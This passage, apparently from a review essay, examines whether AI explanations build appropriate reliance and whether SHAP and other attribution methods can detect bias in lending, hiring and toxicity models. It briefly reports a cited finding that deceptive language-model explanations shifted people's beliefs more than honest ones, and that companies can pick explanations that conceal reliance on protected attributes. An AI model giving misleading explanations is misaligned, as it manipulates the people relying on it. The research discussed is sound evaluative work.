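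Revealing Reality also interviewed three recruitment professionals, who had different concerns. The owner of a company that sells screening software emphasised consent and compliance with rules such as the EU AI Act, and said the product was meant to assess candidates without bias. An agency recruiter mentioned a privacy policy that few candidates read. An in-house recruiter planned a web guide to AI for applicants, and had staff score video interviews by hand to avoid bias. These measures may be worthwhile, but a rejected applicant would not learn from any of them what to contest or improve.

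All the focus groups reacted badly to fully automated hiring decisions, though most participants did not believe that employers hired this way. The regulator, the ICO, has since concluded in *Recruitment rewired* that many employers who automate recruitment probably do rely on solely automated decisions for part of the process.

Developers mostly want explanations so they can fix their models. For *Explainable Machine Learning in Deployment* (2020), Bhatt and colleagues interviewed about 50 people at some 30 organisations and found that engineers debugging their own models used explanations far more than the people affected by the models did. An engineer can use a ranking of inputs to change the model and test it again, but a job seeker assessed by the model can't. The study predates the wide use of language models, which have since made it easy to attach a paragraph of reasons to every decision.

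### Trust, reliance and appropriate reliance

Trust is an attitude, so researchers usually measure it with questionnaires. Reliance is behaviour, such as accepting or rejecting a system's advice. People may rely on a system without trusting it, as when an employee has to use a tool they distrust. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviews studies of a more demanding goal, appropriate reliance, which means following the system when it is right and overruling it when it is wrong. To do this, a person must be able to recognise when the system is wrong.

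Suppose a tool advises two recruiters on the same 100 applicants and is right about 80 of them. The first recruiter always follows it and gets 80 decisions right. The second follows it in 72 of the 80 cases where it is right and overrules it in 15 of the 20 where it is wrong. She gets 87 decisions right while following the tool only 77 times. A company that measured success by trust or by how often staff accepted the advice would prefer the first recruiter.

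### How closely explanations and trust are related

Atf and Lewis (2025), in *Is Trust Correlated with Explainability In AI?*, combined the results of 90 studies published between 2017 and 2024. The average correlation between explainability and trust was about 0.20 (95% confidence interval 0.17 to 0.22), which means that differences in explainability account for about 4% of the variation in trust (0.20 squared). Atf and Lewis call the correlation "moderate" in their abstract, but it is weak on their own scale.

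The individual studies disagreed widely, so the result is less settled than the narrow interval suggests. About 78% of the variation between their results reflects real differences between studies rather than chance. The spread that Atf and Lewis report implies that the true correlation could be anywhere from roughly zero to nearly 0.4, depending on the system and the users. The direction of causation is also uncertain, because people who already trust a system may judge its explanations more favorably.

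Sometimes trust has little to do with explanations. Atf and Lewis describe a project in Vienna in which residents helped create a tool that showed their carbon footprints. The residents appreciated the detailed account of the tool's data and calculations, but they trusted the tool mainly because researchers had made it rather than a for-profit company.

Even an explanation with no content may increase trust. Eiband and colleagues (2019), in *The Impact of Placebic Explanations on Trust in Intelligent Systems*, had 30 people use a nutrition recommender with real explanations, explanations that conveyed no information, or no explanations. Empty explanations produced levels of trust similar to real ones. With so few people in three groups, the study could easily have missed a difference, so it is suggestive at best.

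### Explanations that people barely read

In *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?*, Spillner, Ringe and colleagues (2025) found a related problem by accident. Online participants predicted whether Portuguese university students would graduate or drop out, saw an AI's suggestion, and then made a final prediction. Some saw only the suggestion, while others also saw which facts about the student had influenced it, shown as coloured highlighting, a bar chart or text. The AI was right in 11 of 15 cases, and the analysis covered 283 participants.

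To catch careless participants, the researchers hid an instruction in one explanation that told readers to choose the wrong answer. Most participants (87%) missed it, even though they had passed an ordinary attention check. The test was harsh because it came in the easiest case, where the AI agreed with everybody's first choice. But in 45% of cases participants spent less than five seconds on the AI's explanation, and they took about half as long when the AI agreed with them as when it did not.

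The explanations still affected their decisions. When the AI disagreed with someone's first choice, a text explanation multiplied the odds of switching to the AI's answer by 6.5, compared with no explanation. Someone who would otherwise have switched 36% of the time would then switch 79% of the time. Bar charts multiplied the odds by 4.9, while highlighting had no significant effect. The estimate for text is very imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval from about 2 to 22. Some of the difference may also come from how the study was run. The groups with no explanation or with highlighting took part in an earlier round and saw suggestions that the researchers had fixed in advance, while the other two groups saw the output of a real model.

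The 6.5 applies to people with no previous experience of AI. Among those who had some, the multiple was only about 1.8. The table shows how often people who saw text explanations gave up their first choice for the AI's answer:

| | AI was right | AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| No previous experience of AI | 76.7% | 73.3% |
| Previous experience of AI | 51.1% | 36.9% |

People without experience of AI switched almost as readily to a wrong answer as to a right one, so the text persuaded them without helping them judge the advice. Those with experience were better at telling right answers from wrong ones, but they rejected about half of the suggestions that would have corrected their mistakes. Spillner and colleagues present these figures as exploratory because they had set out to study something else.

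### Persuasive explanations from a language model

In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026) ran a larger and better controlled experiment, and registered their hypotheses in advance. Each of 320 participants judged 20 cases from one of two datasets, deciding either whether a student would pass a course or whether a person earned above a certain income. Everyone saw a prediction by GPT-4o, a now well outdated OpenAI model. A quarter of the participants saw only the prediction, and the others also saw a neutral, persuasive or extremely persuasive explanation of it.

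The explanations did not significantly change accuracy, but people who saw the neutral explanations followed the AI significantly more often than people who saw only its predictions. Mildly persuasive explanations had a similar effect that narrowly missed significance. Extremely persuasive ones had less effect, perhaps because readers found them overdone.

Marusich and colleagues then examined where the extra reliance came from. People who saw only predictions were fairly good at following the right ones and rejecting the wrong ones. Those who also saw explanations followed wrong predictions more often, and this increase was at least as large as the one for right predictions. This analysis was exploratory, and the finding on accuracy also needs some caution because an experiment of this size could miss a small gain. The AI was right about 70% of the time, so if people followed both right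 and wrong predictions 5 percentage points more often, their accuracy would rise by only 2 points.

Newer models might write better explanations. The researchers generated some with newer models and found them similar enough to expect the same pattern, but did not test them on people.

People who understand a model better do not necessarily make different decisions. Marusich and colleagues describe a 2025 study by Martens and colleagues, who used a language model to turn another model's SHAP values into short stories. Readers understood that model's reasoning much better from the stories than from the raw values, but they were no more or less likely to agree with its decisions.

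### How few researchers test explanations on people

For *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans* (2025), Suh, Smith and colleagues worked with a librarian to find 18,254 papers with keywords related to explainability or interpretability. Only 253 contained terms suggesting that people had helped to evaluate a method, and only 128 of those (0.7% of all the papers found) reported a human study of some kind.

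The true share is probably somewhat higher, because a search for particular terms will miss studies that describe their participants in other words. The share is higher in the fairness literature that Deck and colleagues surveyed, at about one in six. Some papers don't need human participants, such as those that only prove a mathematical property of a method. But a researcher who claims that a method makes a model understandable to loan officers cannot support that claim with tests on data alone.

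Even studies that recruit people often measure how much participants say they trust an AI system, which doesn't show whether they rely on it appropriately. Of the 90 studies in Atf and Lewis's analysis, 60 measured trust mainly with surveys and questionnaires. Raees and Papangelis found 22 peer-reviewed experiments that measured appropriate reliance by what people did. In 20 of those, the participants were novices, so there is little evidence about experienced recruiters, credit officers or caseworkers.

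### Why more trust can make an unfair system worse

Atf and Lewis distinguish trust from trustworthiness, which is a property of the system itself. Trusting an unreliable or unfair system is a mistake, and an explanation that increases people's trust in it makes that mistake more likely. Atf and Lewis quote the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin and colleagues, who recommend inherently interpretable models but warn that such models "could also engender distrust". Rudin does not consider this a defect, because the point of reading a model is to decide whether it deserves trust.

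Misplaced trust also makes bias harder to discover. Suppose a lender's model wrongly refuses 200 creditworthy women and 100 creditworthy men. If a tenth of each group would normally complain, the lender would receive 20 complaints from women and 10 from men. If a plausible explanation persuades half of these people not to complain, the lender receives only 10 and 5. The model is just as unfair as before, but a regulator who relies on complaints has less reason to investigate. Metikoš warned that explanations might placate people in this way.

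A company that profits from the system may welcome that result. It also chooses the format and wording of its explanations, which gives it some control over how convincing they are. Marusich and colleagues cite a 2025 experiment in which deceptive explanations by language models changed people's beliefs about misinformation more often than honest ones did.

### The case for better explanations

Defenders of explanations can reply that these results come from poor designs, and that the right aim was always appropriate reliance. Some evidence supports them. Marusich and colleagues cite an experiment at a public art festival in which explanations helped people make better decisions about which mushrooms to pick. Among the 22 studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, attempts to help people rely on AI appropriately worked in 7, made things worse in 5 and had no clear effect in 6. But explanations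 were only one of the aids tried, so 7 out of 22 is not a success rate for explanations. A 2022 meta-analysis, also cited by Marusich and colleagues, found that adding explanations to an AI's prediction often did not improve decisions further.

Changing how people use an AI's advice may help more than rewriting its explanations. Spillner and colleagues cite a 2021 study in which Buçinca and colleagues tested several ways of making people think before accepting an AI's advice, such as having them decide for themselves first. These methods reduced over-reliance more than simple explanations did, but participants liked them less. A company that chose between designs by asking users which they preferred could easily pick the less effective one. Deciding first also does not eliminate over-reliance. Everyone in Spillner's analysis did so, but when the AI disagreed with them and was wrong, they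 still switched to its answer 34% of the time.

Even appropriate reliance would not guarantee fairness, because these experiments score decisions against recorded outcomes. In the income task, the correct answer was what people had earned in the 1990s, when American women earned less than men on average. A lender could use accurate income predictions to set credit limits and still give women lower limits than men on average.

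Explanations are most likely to help when the reader can check them against other evidence. If a screening tool lists a missing forklift licence as the reason for rejecting an applicant, a recruiter can look at the CV and overrule the tool if the licence is there. However, one CV cannot show her whether the tool misses women's licences more often than men's.

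## What theory says an explanation can show about bias

The participants in those experiments often skimmed or misjudged explanations. Mathematics can establish what a careful reader can learn from a correctly calculated explanation. For SHAP, this depends on the version of the method and the complexity of the model.

### The Shapley value

SHAP takes its formula from the Shapley value, published in 1953 as a way to divide a team's earnings among its members. For an input i, it is

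φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

where Σ means adding up the results for every possible set S of the other inputs, including the empty set. The number of inputs is n, and |S| is how many of them are in S. The term v(S) is the output to expect from the model when only the inputs in S are known, so the last bracket is the change in that expectation when i becomes known as well. The exclamation marks are factorials (3! = 3 × 2 × 1). They give each set S a weight, namely the share of all possible orders in which exactly the inputs in S come before i. The Shapley value is therefore the average change that input i makes, over every order in which someone could reveal the inputs one by one.

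The formula does not specify how to calculate v(S). The model needs a value for every input, so SHAP has to fill in the unknown ones. Interventional SHAP uses values from the whole population, whatever the known inputs are. Conditional SHAP uses values from people who share the known inputs, which preserves the correlations in the data.

The two are easy to confuse. Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum point out in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI* (2019) that the 2017 paper introducing SHAP defined the conditional version but approximated it with the interventional one because that is easier to compute.

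### One score, two attributions

Suppose a lender's credit score is 0.2 + 0.5x, where x runs from 0 to 1 and measures how steadily the applicant has been employed. Gender is also an input, but its weight is zero. Equal numbers of men and women apply, and x averages 0.8 for men and 0.4 for women. The average score is 0.6 for men, 0.4 for women and 0.5 overall. The model has no direct bias, but it disadvantages women by using steady employment, which is a proxy for gender here.

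With two inputs, the calculation needs only four values of v(S):

| Known inputs | Interventional SHAP | Conditional SHAP |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Gender only | 0.5 | 0.6 for a man, 0.4 for a woman |
| x only | 0.2 + 0.5x | 0.2 + 0.5x |
| Both | 0.2 + 0.5x | 0.2 + 0.5x |

Gender and x can be revealed in two orders, each with a weight of one half. In interventional SHAP, revealing gender first leaves the expected score at 0.5, and revealing it after x doesn't change the expected score either, so gender's attribution is 0 for everyone.

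In conditional SHAP, learning that the applicant is a man before learning x raises the expected score from 0.5 to 0.6, a change of +0.1. Learning it after x changes nothing, because x already determines the score. Conditional SHAP averages the two changes, which gives +0.05. For a woman, the changes are −0.1 and 0, which average to −0.05.

Both answers are correct because the two methods measure different things. Interventional SHAP measures how the score would change if someone changed the gender entry on the form, and it wouldn't change at all. Conditional SHAP measures how much an observer learns about the score from knowing the applicant's gender, which is informative because gender predicts x.

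A reader who mixes up the two questions could wrongly conclude from interventional SHAP's zero that women do as well as men, or from conditional SHAP's ±0.05 that the lender uses gender. For example, a man and a woman who both have x = 0.6 both score 0.5. Conditional SHAP gives the man +0.05 for gender and −0.05 for x, and gives the woman the reverse, even though the lender applied the same formula to both.

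### Which version suits a search for bias

Researchers disagree about whether an input that the model ignores should ever get credit. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020) calls this the "indirect influence" debate. Some researchers welcome such credit because it can reveal proxies, while others find it paradoxical. Janzing and colleagues firmly hold the second view. In their simplest example, two inputs always have the same value and the model outputs the value of one, yet conditional SHAP splits the credit equally between them.

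Chen, Janizek and colleagues think the choice between interventional and conditional SHAP depends on the purpose (*True to the Model or True to the Data?*, 2020). They trained a model on loan records and let hypothetical applicants set the inputs that each method ranked highest to their average values. Applicants who followed interventional SHAP's ranking reduced their predicted risk of default much more, because conditional SHAP's ranking led some applicants to change inputs that barely affected the model. But conditional SHAP was better at finding which genes drove a simulated response to a cancer drug, where the aim was to understand the biology rather than a particular model.

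Chen and colleagues also suggest using conditional SHAP to detect bias. They trained a model to predict deaths without giving it people's body mass index, then included the index in the explanation. Interventional SHAP attributed none of the prediction to the index, but conditional SHAP attributed some, because the index correlated with inputs the model did use. An analyst could do the same with a protected attribute that a company has removed from its model. Chen and colleagues concede that a simple check of correlations would also find the inputs that act as proxies for the attribute.

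Interventional SHAP also has a drawback in that it runs the model on combinations of inputs that may never occur. According to *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), some researchers in risk management prefer the conditional version because these combinations can give strongly correlated inputs implausibly large attributions.

To detect direct bias, though, an investigator may need the unrealistic combinations. Suppose every man had x = 0.8 and every woman x = 0.4. The lender's formula would then give the same scores as a model that awarded 0.6 to men and 0.4 to women, and conditional SHAP would give identical attributions for both models. To tell them apart, someone has to enter a man with x = 0.4, although no such man exists. An outsider who has only a list of past decisions cannot do this. *Quantifying Feature Contributions to Overall Disparity Using Information Theory* (2022) addresses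 that situation, but its method gives only an input's "potential" contribution to a gap, estimated from statistical relationships.

### Tracing a gap to an input

SHAP is more useful for finding bias when an analyst averages its attributions by group, as the SHAP documentation's tutorial *Explaining quantitative measures of fairness* describes. Each person's attributions add up to the difference between their score and the average score, so the differences between men's and women's average attributions for each feature must add up to the gap between the two groups' average scores.

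In the lending example, interventional SHAP gives x an attribution of 0.5 × (x − 0.6). That averages +0.10 for men and −0.10 for women:

| | Average for men | Average for women | Share of the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| x | +0.10 | −0.10 | 0.20 |
| Gender | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | +0.10 | −0.10 | 0.20 |

The whole gap of 0.20 comes through x, so a developer who wants to close it can start there. Conditional SHAP would instead assign 0.10 to x and 0.10 to gender. For a formula this simple, multiplying the weight of 0.5 by the 0.4 difference in average x gives the same 0.20. SHAP is worthwhile when a model is too complex to have a single weight for each input.

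The method requires data on which applicants are men and which are women. Anyone with that data can find the gap by subtraction, so here SHAP finds a disparity that an output audit would also have found.

One exception comes from the tutorial, which simulates 10,000 loan applicants, with men and women equally likely to default, and then introduces errors into the data. In one version, the records understate women's job histories, which makes women look riskier, but also miss some of their defaults, which makes them look safer. The missing defaults affect the model through a shopping score that correlates with sex. The two errors cancel out, leaving no measurable gap between men's and women's average scores, but the decomposition shows both errors clearly. Women who did not shop at the brand in question got worse scores than they deserved. An auditor could have found these women by comparing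 subgroups, but would have had to think of the right ones to compare.

The decomposition does not identify the cause of a gap. In the simulation, the shopping score was accurate but the default records were wrong. The tutorial separates the two errors by adding sex to the model as a diagnostic. The shopping score's part of the gap then shifts to sex, while the job-history part stays the same. This result is easier to interpret in a simulation, because the designer knows that men and women default equally often. With real applicants, as the tutorial acknowledges, understated incomes and incomes that really are lower would produce the same result, though they call for different remedies.

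The decomposition also does not show whether the lender is justified in using x. Steady employment may be a good predictor of repayment, or it may mostly reflect who took time off to look after children. The SHAP values would be 0.20 and 0 in both cases.

### The impossibility theorems

A rejected applicant has only one explanation and usually wants it to answer a specific question, such as whether a higher income would have helped. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) proved in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* that SHAP cannot guarantee a correct answer to such a question when the model is complex.

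The lending example shows part of the reason. An applicant with x = 0.6 gets an attribution of 0 for x, because 0.6 is the average, even though the score depends only on x. SHAP measures how x moved the score away from the average, not how the score would change if x changed. If the formula is a straight line, an explanation for almost any other applicant would show that the score depends on x, but with a complex model the same problem can arise for any applicant.

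The main theorem covers every attribution method with two properties, completeness and linearity. Completeness is the adding-up property that the group averages relied on. Linearity means that if a model adds together separate functions of each input, an input's attribution depends only on its own function. SHAP has both properties, as does Integrated Gradients, a popular method for neural networks.

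The theorem also rests on two assumptions:

- The input can vary continuously around the applicant's value, and the data used for comparison include some values further away. Bilodeau and colleagues write that the proof would also work for inputs with more than a few separate values.
- The model could be any of a rich class, which includes models that behave in any chosen way near the applicant and follow a few straight-line pieces elsewhere. Neural networks of reasonable size meet this condition, but linear models do not.

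Suppose someone uses the attribution alone to judge whether a model responds to small changes in an applicant's income. Sensitivity is the chance of flagging a model that does respond, and specificity is the chance of clearing one that does not, each for the least favourable model. The theorem states that

specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity.

A test that catches 90% of the models that respond to income may therefore clear as few as 10% of those that do not, which is no better than flagging 90% of models at random.

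For any attribution and any behaviour near the applicant, the proof constructs a model that has both. Changing the model's outputs for distant applicants shifts the average until the attribution takes the chosen value. Income can therefore have the same attribution in two models, even though earning more helps the applicant in one and hurts in the other.

The theorem describes a worst case, so attributions may be more reliable for models trained on real data. But Bilodeau and colleagues also studied a very simple family of curves and showed that, for a curve drawn at random, the attribution has the wrong sign between a quarter and half of the time. Their experiments with trained neural networks mostly supported the same conclusion.

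The theorem does not cover inputs with only two values, as recorded sex usually has, and an attribution of 0 for such an input can still mislead. Suppose a model uses only sex and income, which are unrelated, and equal numbers of men and women apply. Averaged over all incomes, the model scores men 0.1 lower than women, but at one man's income it scores men 0.1 higher than women. Interventional SHAP averages these two effects, which cancel, and gives his sex an attribution of 0. A paired test, which changes his recorded sex and runs the model again, would detect the direct bias because his score would fall by 0.1.

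### What one explanation reveals about other people

Bias against a group depends on how a model treats many people, so it matters whether an explanation for one applicant reveals anything about the rest. In *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?*, Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025) call an explanation informative if it rules out some pattern of predictions for other cases that was still possible given the applicant's score alone.

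They proved that interventional SHAP is uninformative in this sense if the reader knows only that the model is a decision tree, with no limit on its size. A large enough tree can match the applicant's score and attributions exactly and still treat any finite sample of other people in any way. Collecting any finite number of additional explanations does not help. SHAP becomes informative once the reader knows a limit on the tree's depth, which is the largest number of successive tests it can apply to a person. Averaging attributions by group avoids the problem, because the analyst already has the score of everyone in the comparison.

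Counterfactual explanations, which the Court of Justice suggested in the Dun & Bradstreet case, have a similar weakness. If the model can be arbitrarily complex, learning that some change would have reversed a decision is uninformative unless the change is known to be the smallest that would do so. Any case that differs less from the original must then get the same decision. But the software that generates counterfactuals does not usually guarantee that it has found the smallest change.

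Günther and colleagues suggest supplying explanations together with facts about the model's simplicity or stability. Bilodeau and colleagues recommend testing the model directly. They calculate that if there is a limit on how fast the model's output can change, roughly 20,000 runs are enough to test whether small changes to ten inputs matter, catching more than 90% of real effects with no false alarms. A regulator with access to a scoring model could easily do this, but a rejected applicant could not.

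A model's outputs can also look fair when its reasoning is not. *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* describes two hypothetical loan applicants who are identical except for their protected group. Both are approved, but the model counts debt more heavily against one and gives the other more credit for income. A faithful explanation would reveal this difference, which approval rates would not show. A thorough paired test would also reveal it, because if debt counts more against one group, pairs of applicants with larger debts will get different scores.

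### Who chooses the explanation

In most disputes, the company whose decision is being challenged chooses between interventional and conditional SHAP. Bordt, Finck and colleagues (2022) argue in *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts* that this undermines explanations as a legal safeguard. Their argument supports Metikoš's complaint that companies can choose explanations that suit them, because a complex model has no single true reason for a decision and many explanations are defensible.

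The company has many choices in how it explains a decision. On a standard German credit dataset, Bordt and colleagues found more than 100 different counterfactual explanations for each applicant. The choice of model also matters. On a diabetes dataset, two models agreed on 94% of their predictions, but SHAP could explain the same prediction quite differently for each model. In a constructed example with two groups of people, comparing someone with everybody instead of with their own group moved almost all of SHAP's attribution from one input to another. Each of these choices can be reasonable, which makes them hard to contest in court.

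Explanations can also be made to conceal a model's reliance on protected attributes.

Bordt and colleagues add that letting an examiner check the explanations would not make them useful. To check whether an explanation fits the model, the examiner must be able to run the model on cases of her choice, and she could then test it for discrimination directly, without the explanations. Even with full access to the code, she could not determine which of several reasonable explanations was correct.

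This argument is convincing for explanations that a company supplies about itself. It does not apply to an examiner who runs SHAP herself to find which input produces a gap, and Bordt and colleagues accept that an examiner's own tests might resemble explanation methods. They also consider explanations useful where everyone shares a goal, as when developers debug their own model. Similarly, a bank that wants to remove a disparity has good reason to choose the most revealing explanation it can find.

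### The case for readable models

Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, recommends using inherently interpretable models for high-stakes decisions instead of explaining black boxes. She argues that if an explanation matched a model perfectly, it would be the model, and nobody would need the original. A simpler explanation must therefore be wrong somewhere. If it agrees with the model 90% of the time, it is wrong in one case in ten, and the reader can't tell which.

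Rudin's argument is strongest against methods like LIME, which build a simpler stand-in for the model. SHAP's attributions can be exactly right, as in the lending example, and still not answer the reader's question. Her suggestion to call such results "summaries of predictions" fits them better.

A stand-in can also predict a model's outputs well while using different inputs. Rudin thinks this happened when ProPublica investigated COMPAS, a tool that forecasts reoffending. ProPublica fitted a formula that included race and concluded that COMPAS depended on race even after allowing for age and criminal history. Rudin replies that COMPAS may use age and criminal history in a way the formula did not capture, and that race may have seemed to matter only because of this mismatch. The same objection applies to the logistic regression that Alikhademi and colleagues trained on COMPAS labels, in which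 being African American had one of the largest weights. The objection applies only to the claim of direct bias. COMPAS could still disadvantage Black defendants, which would have to be judged from its scores and errors.

Rudin argues that readable models need not be less accurate, as many people assume, when each input has a clear meaning. She reports that three rules based on age, sex and past offences predicted arrests in Broward County, Florida, as well as COMPAS, which uses more than 130 factors. Long questionnaires also cause unfairness through typing errors. If staff mistype 1% of entries, more than half of COMPAS forms will contain an error, and two identical defendants may get different scores. Her evidence is relevant to credit and welfare scoring, but much less so to a language model that reads CVs.

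Rudin suggests forbidding opaque models for certain high-stakes decisions whenever an interpretable model performs as well. A milder rule would require companies to report how accurate an interpretable model would be. She expects resistance, because a company can't easily charge for each prediction if its model is three rules that customers can apply themselves.

The main objection is that a readable model can still be unfair. The list in Rudin's own example predicts arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, and for anyone with more than three. Direct bias is easy to see in these rules, which can treat a 19-year-old man differently from a 19-year-old woman with the same record. But readers can't tell from the rules how often the list wrongly flags Black defendants compared with white ones without records of race and of who was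 later arrested. The list's overall error rates were also similar to those of COMPAS, so switching to it would help a court understand its mistakes but not reduce their number.

The lender's formula, 0.2 + 0.5x, is about as readable as a model can be, but it doesn't show that women score 0.2 lower on average. Amsterdam had the same problem with a readable model for screening welfare applications. Rudin claims only that readability makes it "much easier to detect and debate possible bias", and the claim about debate holds up well. Once an audit has found the gap, anyone can see that x produces it and argue about whether the lender should use x, without first deciding which version of SHAP to trust.

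## Tests of feature attributions on models with known bias

The impossibility theorems don't settle how well attributions detect bias in ordinary trained models. To test this, researchers need to know beforehand how a model is biased. If SHAP gives race little weight in a bank's model, the model may ignore race, or SHAP may have missed its influence. Researchers therefore build a biased model on purpose, or measure an existing model's bias by other means, and check whether the attributions match the known bias.

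A good test also includes models without the bias. A method that flags every model as biased will catch all the biased ones, but it can't help a regulator distinguish them from the unbiased ones.

### Early tests on images

In *Investigating Bias in Image Classification using Model Explanations*, Tong and Kagal (2020) trained classifiers to tell photos of doctors from photos of nurses. For one classifier, every doctor in the training photos was a man and every nurse a woman. For others, the mix was three to one, balanced or reversed. On new photos, the first classifier was 19.4 percentage points more accurate for male doctors and female nurses than for female doctors and male nurses. With the three-to-one mix, the gap was only 3.7 points.

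They then made saliency maps with a popular method, Grad-CAM, and counted a map as a sign of gender bias if it highlighted the face, head or hair rather than, say, a stethoscope. This sign appeared in 19% of the maps for the classifier with the 19.4-point gap, 20% for the one with the 3.7-point gap, and 16% for the one trained on balanced photos. The maps therefore could not distinguish a severe bias from a slight one.

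A second method, TCAV, measures how strongly a concept makes a model more likely to assign a label. The user defines the concept, such as "man", with example photos. TCAV distinguished the balanced classifier from the others, but it rated the 3.7-point bias almost as severe as the 19.4-point one. Tong and Kagal concluded that an ordinary audit estimated the bias better. An audit need not take more work either, because recording the sex of the person in a photo takes about as much effort as checking a saliency map.

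Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, tested whether explanations reveal a fault that nobody suspects, whereas Tong and Kagal knew they were looking for gender bias. They trained models on images containing planted signals that predicted the label but were irrelevant to the task. The signals were a hospital tag, a striped pattern and a blurred background. The tag was added to the hand X-rays of one age group, so that a model meant to estimate bone age could learn to read the tag instead. To confirm the fault, they added the signal to clean images. A model counted as faulty if this switched its answer to the matching label more than 85% of the time, and as normal if it did so less than 10% of the time.

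They compared the heatmaps from four attribution methods with an ideal map that highlights only the tag. A score above 0.75 means high similarity, and 0.2 to 0.4 means weak similarity. All these scores are for images that contained the tag:

| | Model relies on the tag | Model ignores the tag |
|---|---|---|
| Hand X-rays | 0.65 to 0.81 | 0.46 to 0.61 |
| Knee X-rays | 0.47 to 0.76 | 0.41 to 0.63 |
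| Dog photos | 0.71 to 0.88 | 0.73 to 0.81 |

The left column is fairly encouraging, since someone who suspected that the model relied on the tag could often have confirmed it. But the heatmaps also highlighted the tag when the model did not use it, and the two columns are almost the same for the dog photos. TCAV raised fewer false alarms, but its user has to name the concept first. Neither the heatmaps nor TCAV reliably revealed the blurred background, even when the researchers tested for it.

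Someone who doesn't suspect that a model relies on the tag may look only at images without one, where a heatmap has no tag to highlight. Adebayo and colleagues found that the methods gave no clear warning in that situation, and that people who had not been told of a possible fault did not reliably reject the faulty models.

Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022), in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, replied that explanations do contain the information needed to detect a faulty model, but that people often can't see it. For each planted signal they trained 200 image models, half of them faulty. They then trained a separate classifier to judge from a single explanation whether the model behind it was faulty. Given heatmaps from models it had not seen, this classifier was right at least 98% of the time on one dataset and 72% to 83% on the other; guessing would be right 50% of the time.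 It often succeeded even on images without the signal.

The finding about heatmaps is valid, but it doesn't solve the problem of unsuspected faults. The classifier had learned from 70 models with the same planted signal, so someone had to know about the fault before the classifier could be built.

### Identity words in hate-speech detection

*Bridging Fairness and Explainability* (Wang, Jobanputra and colleagues, 2025) is the most thorough test on social bias. It studied models that label online comments as toxic or non-toxic, which sometimes treat the mere mention of a group as a sign of toxicity. The researchers selected comments that mentioned Black or white people, women or men, or Christians, Muslims or Jews. They left out comments with slurs, because a slur is legitimate evidence of toxicity. They tested two older language models, BERT and RoBERTa, which they trained for the task, and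 three small chat models from the Llama and Qwen families, which they only prompted.

First they measured the bias directly, by swapping the identity words and running the model again:

individual unfairness = | probability of the predicted label − average probability of that label after swapping |

Suppose a model gives a comment about Muslims an 80% probability of being toxic, and gives the Christian and Jewish versions 70% and 66%. The average of the two swapped versions is 68%, so the individual unfairness is 12 percentage points.

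They then applied 16 variants of 11 attribution methods to the original comments and recorded the largest attribution, positive or negative, that each variant gave to an identity word. If attributions reveal bias, comments with large attributions on identity words should also be the ones whose predictions change most after a swap. The table shows the correlation between the two for comments that mention race:

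| Method | BERT | Qwen3-4B |
|---|---|---|
| Occlusion, ignoring direction | 0.66 | 0.26 |
| Attention | 0.62 | 0.14 |
| Gradient, combined by size | 0.50 | 0.32 |
| KernelSHAP | 0.21 | 0.02 |
| Gradient, averaged | 0.06 | 0.06 |

Occlusion removes a word and records how much the output changes. Attention methods use the weights a language model assigns to each word. Gradient methods measure how sensitive the output is to small changes in the numbers that represent a word. Each word has hundreds of these numbers, and averaging their sensitivities lets positive and negative values cancel, which probably explains the poor result in the last row. KernelSHAP, a common way of approximating SHAP for any model, did badly here. LIME was not tested. The figures are averages of absolute correlations, so even a random explanation would score slightly above zero.

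Wang and colleagues also used the better gradient method to split 4,000 of Qwen3-4B's predictions into halves with higher and lower attributions on identity words. Swapping those words changed the probability by an average of 5.02 points in the higher half and 0.09 points in the lower half. With an average that low, fewer than 40 of the 2,000 predictions in the lower half can have changed by 5 points or more, so a reviewer could safely have set that half aside. Being in the higher half had a correlation of only 0.19 with individual unfairness, which suggests that this half mixed many predictions that barely changed with some that changed a lot.

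Asking a language model did not work as well as the gradient method. When Wang and colleagues asked Qwen3-4B whether stereotypes had influenced its answers, it replied yes for only 86 of the 4,000, and those 86 were less biased than the rest. The larger GPT-OSS-120B did better, but still much worse than the gradient method. Both models date from 2025, so these results are weak evidence about current ones.

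The gradient result is the best evidence so far that attributions can detect bias in single predictions. But the method needs a list of identity words, and anyone with such a list can usually swap the words and measure the bias directly. With two groups, that takes one more run of the model per comment. Attributions would be more useful for comments where a swap makes no sense, such as a remark about a religious custom that has no counterpart in another faith. The test can't measure how well they work on those comments, though, because it checks attributions against the results of swaps.

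The list doesn't have to be complete. When the researchers cut the gender list from 222 words for each sex to a few pronouns, such as "he" and "her", detection barely worsened. A small trial on the sentiment of tweets gave similar results to the main study. However, even with the shortest list, someone must first decide to look for gender bias.

### Choosing the fairest model

A company that has several versions of a model may want to pick the least biased one. Wang and colleagues tried this with seven versions of each trained model and four of each prompted model, most of which they had modified to reduce bias. They ranked the versions by their average attribution on identity words, using 200 to 500 comments, and compared this ranking with the versions' individual unfairness on separate test comments.

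No attribution method consistently did as well as swapping the words in the first set of comments. For the prompted models, the ranking by swaps matched the test ranking perfectly. Wang and colleagues suggest that techniques for reducing bias also change the attributions, so a score of 0.3 does not mean the same thing in two versions of a model. Comparing predictions within one model avoids that problem. The researchers advise against choosing models by their explanations, which also often take more computing than measuring bias directly.

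Neither approach predicted group fairness, meaning how much accuracy and error rates differed between groups in the test comments. Small samples may partly explain this. If a fifth of 500 comments are toxic, each of two groups has about 50 toxic comments. An error rate measured on 50 comments is typically off by 6 or 7 percentage points, and the gaps between the groups were often no larger than that.

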